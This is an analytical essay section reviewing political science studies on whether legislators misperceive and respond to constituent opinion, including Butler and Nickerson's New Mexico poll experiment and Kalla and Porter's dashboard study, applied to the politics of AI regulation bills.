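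Legislators may ignore majority opinion because they don't know what it is. Broockman and Skovron asked 3,765 state politicians what their constituents thought about nine issues (*Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, 2018). In both 2012 and 2014, politicians from both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative policies, Republicans most of all. This may be partly because Republican citizens had been especially likely to contact legislators.

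If legislators regard AI regulation as a typical liberal cause, they will probably underestimate support for it in the same way. This is uncertain because voters of the two parties differ little on AI safety, and the nine issues did not include it.

Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2019) found similar errors among senior staff in Congress. Staffers who relied more on business and conservative groups for information had less accurate views of their constituents' opinions. In an experiment, staffers were also more likely to consider a letter representative of their constituents when it came from a business than from ordinary people.

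The same survey tested whether donations change minds, using a list experiment. This method lets people admit to something embarrassing without saying so directly:

1. Researchers give a random half of the respondents a list of harmless statements and ask only how many are true of them.
2. The other half see the same list with one sensitive statement added, in this case that they had changed their opinion about legislation after a group gave their member of Congress a campaign contribution.
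3. The difference between the two averages estimates the share for whom the sensitive statement is true. If the averages were 1.50 and 1.95, for example, the share would be 45%.

The actual estimate was about 45%, but list experiments are imprecise. With 50 staffers in each half and a standard deviation of one statement, the margin of error would be 39 percentage points. The statement also covers any change of opinion after a donation, so a staffer may have been persuaded by a group's arguments at a meeting that the donation helped it get.

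People who try to influence legislators also misjudge the public. According to the Niskanen Center, a US think tank, Alexander Furnas found that unelected elites, including lobbyists, officials and journalists, overestimate how much the public agrees with them. A lobbyist who considers an AI bill foolish may therefore sincerely tell a legislator that voters agree.

### Two experiments on giving legislators polls

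If legislators depart from public opinion because they don't know what it is, accurate polls should change how they vote. In *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote*, Butler and Nickerson (2011) tested this in New Mexico in the summer of 2008, when the governor called a special session on his spending proposals. They surveyed 10,690 residents about the proposals, sent a randomly chosen half of the legislature the results for their own districts, and compared how the two halves voted.

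Butler and Nickerson examined whether legislators' votes matched opinion in their districts. An average of all yes votes could have hidden the effect, because learning constituents' views should increase support for popular proposals and reduce it for unpopular ones. Legislators who had received the survey results were "much more likely" to vote in line with their constituents than those who had not.

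Random selection makes this better evidence of cause and effect than any comparison of polls and laws, but the experiment was small. New Mexico has 112 legislators, and only 18 voted against the tax rebate, so the estimated effect depends on the decisions of a few people. Vote Smart, which records legislators' votes, lists the results as 51 to 16 in the House and 36 to 2 in the Senate, so the rebate would have passed without the experiment.

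The district results were also fairly imprecise, though legislators apparently found them good enough. If respondents were spread evenly, each of the 70 House districts had about 150, for a margin of error of eight points.

Some of the legislators who received no results may have heard about them from colleagues, which would make the two groups more alike and hide part of the effect. A 2014 reanalysis by Alexander Coppock seemed to confirm this and put the total effect at nearly twice the original estimate. In *Information Spillovers* (2016), Coppock withdrew that conclusion after finding a coding error that had treated all legislators as equally close in ideology. The corrected analysis provides too little evidence to conclude that the information spread.

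Kalla and Porter (2020), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, invited a much larger group of 2,346 legislators to view an online dashboard of their constituents' opinions, based on a large 2016 national survey. Despite repeated efforts to reach them, only 11% opened it in the first of two studies and 2.3% in the second. Those who did were no better at judging what their constituents thought.

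| | Butler and Nickerson | Kalla and Porter |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators | One state legislature | 2,346 legislators |
| What they received | Survey results for their district | An invitation to look up estimates |
| Subject | Proposals before a special session | Well-known national issues |
| What the researchers measured | Votes | Use of the data and accuracy of perceptions |
| Result | Votes moved towards district opinion | Little use and no gain in accuracy |

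The studies measured different things, so they do not directly contradict each other. A New Mexico legislator could change one vote after reading a poll and still have a poor idea of what constituents thought about abortion or guns. Kalla and Porter's results do not show how legislators would vote after reading a poll on a bill they were about to decide.

Another likely reason is that Butler and Nickerson sent each legislator a few relevant numbers, whereas Kalla and Porter's legislators had to look for them. Low use of the dashboard also makes any effect hard to detect. If it had made everyone who opened it ten points more accurate, average accuracy among all those invited would have risen by only 1.1 points, because only 11% opened it.

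The subject probably mattered most. New Mexico's legislators faced new proposals in a short session and had few other signs of what voters wanted. Legislators have taken positions on familiar national issues for years and may think they already know what their districts want. Later studies found mixed effects from correcting politicians' misperceptions. In *Correcting Exaggerated Meta-Perceptions Reduces American Legislators' Support for Undemocratic Practices* (2023), state legislators who learned that they had exaggerated the other party's hostility to democracy became less willing to support undemocratic practices. But Adam Thal found that politicians who overestimated their constituents' financial struggles did not change their opinions after he corrected their estimates.

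A researcher on the Kalla and Porter study also warned against reading too much into the result, in the Salon article *Do politicians actually care about your opinions* (2019). The study looked at how state legislators respond to summaries of opinion, so its result may not apply to Congress or to people who turn up at meetings. Legislators who ignore a poll may still respond to 50 constituents in their office.

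A frontier AI bill resembles the New Mexico case in that it is new and not yet a party issue. But AI polls usually report statewide or national numbers and, much like Kalla and Porter's data, are sent to legislators who may not read them. The polls' sponsors also tend to have a stake in the bill, which gives legislators another reason to ignore the results.

### Predictions for a technical bill with wide support

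The theories make different predictions about a technical AI bill that most people support, few vote on and well-funded groups oppose.

| Theory | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | The bill passes with its popular duties intact | Legislators remove duties that most voters want |
| Responsive states with a democratic deficit (Lax and Phillips) | More support improves the bill's chances, but they stay near or below even because salience is low | States with high and low support act alike |
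| Organised interests (Gilens and Page) | The bill fails or shrinks if the groups are united, and does better if they split | A strict bill passes over united opposition |
| Quiet politics (Culpepper) | Opponents win on the details, mostly in private, until public attention rises | Business keeps winning after a long public controversy |
| Misperception (Broockman and Skovron; Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues) | Legislators underestimate support and vote too cautiously | Legislators who know the bill is popular still oppose it |
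| New information (Butler and Nickerson) | District results delivered before a vote move some legislators | Legislators who receive them vote like the rest |

Several theories predict a weakened bill, so the order of events is more informative than that outcome alone. If Culpepper is right, a scandal should strengthen a bill even when the same groups still oppose it. If group alignment matters more, a bill should become stronger when companies change sides, with or without a scandal. The case of Illinois's SB 315 is not enough to tell which explanation is right, because public concern and company support had both grown since 2025.

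Better polling would help a popular bill if legislators wrongly believed that voters opposed it, but not if they knew it was popular and expected no one to punish them for blocking it.

Most of this research measures whether a policy passed or how legislators voted. A study of roll calls would count a yes vote on California's SB 53 as following public opinion whether or not the bill still included audits.
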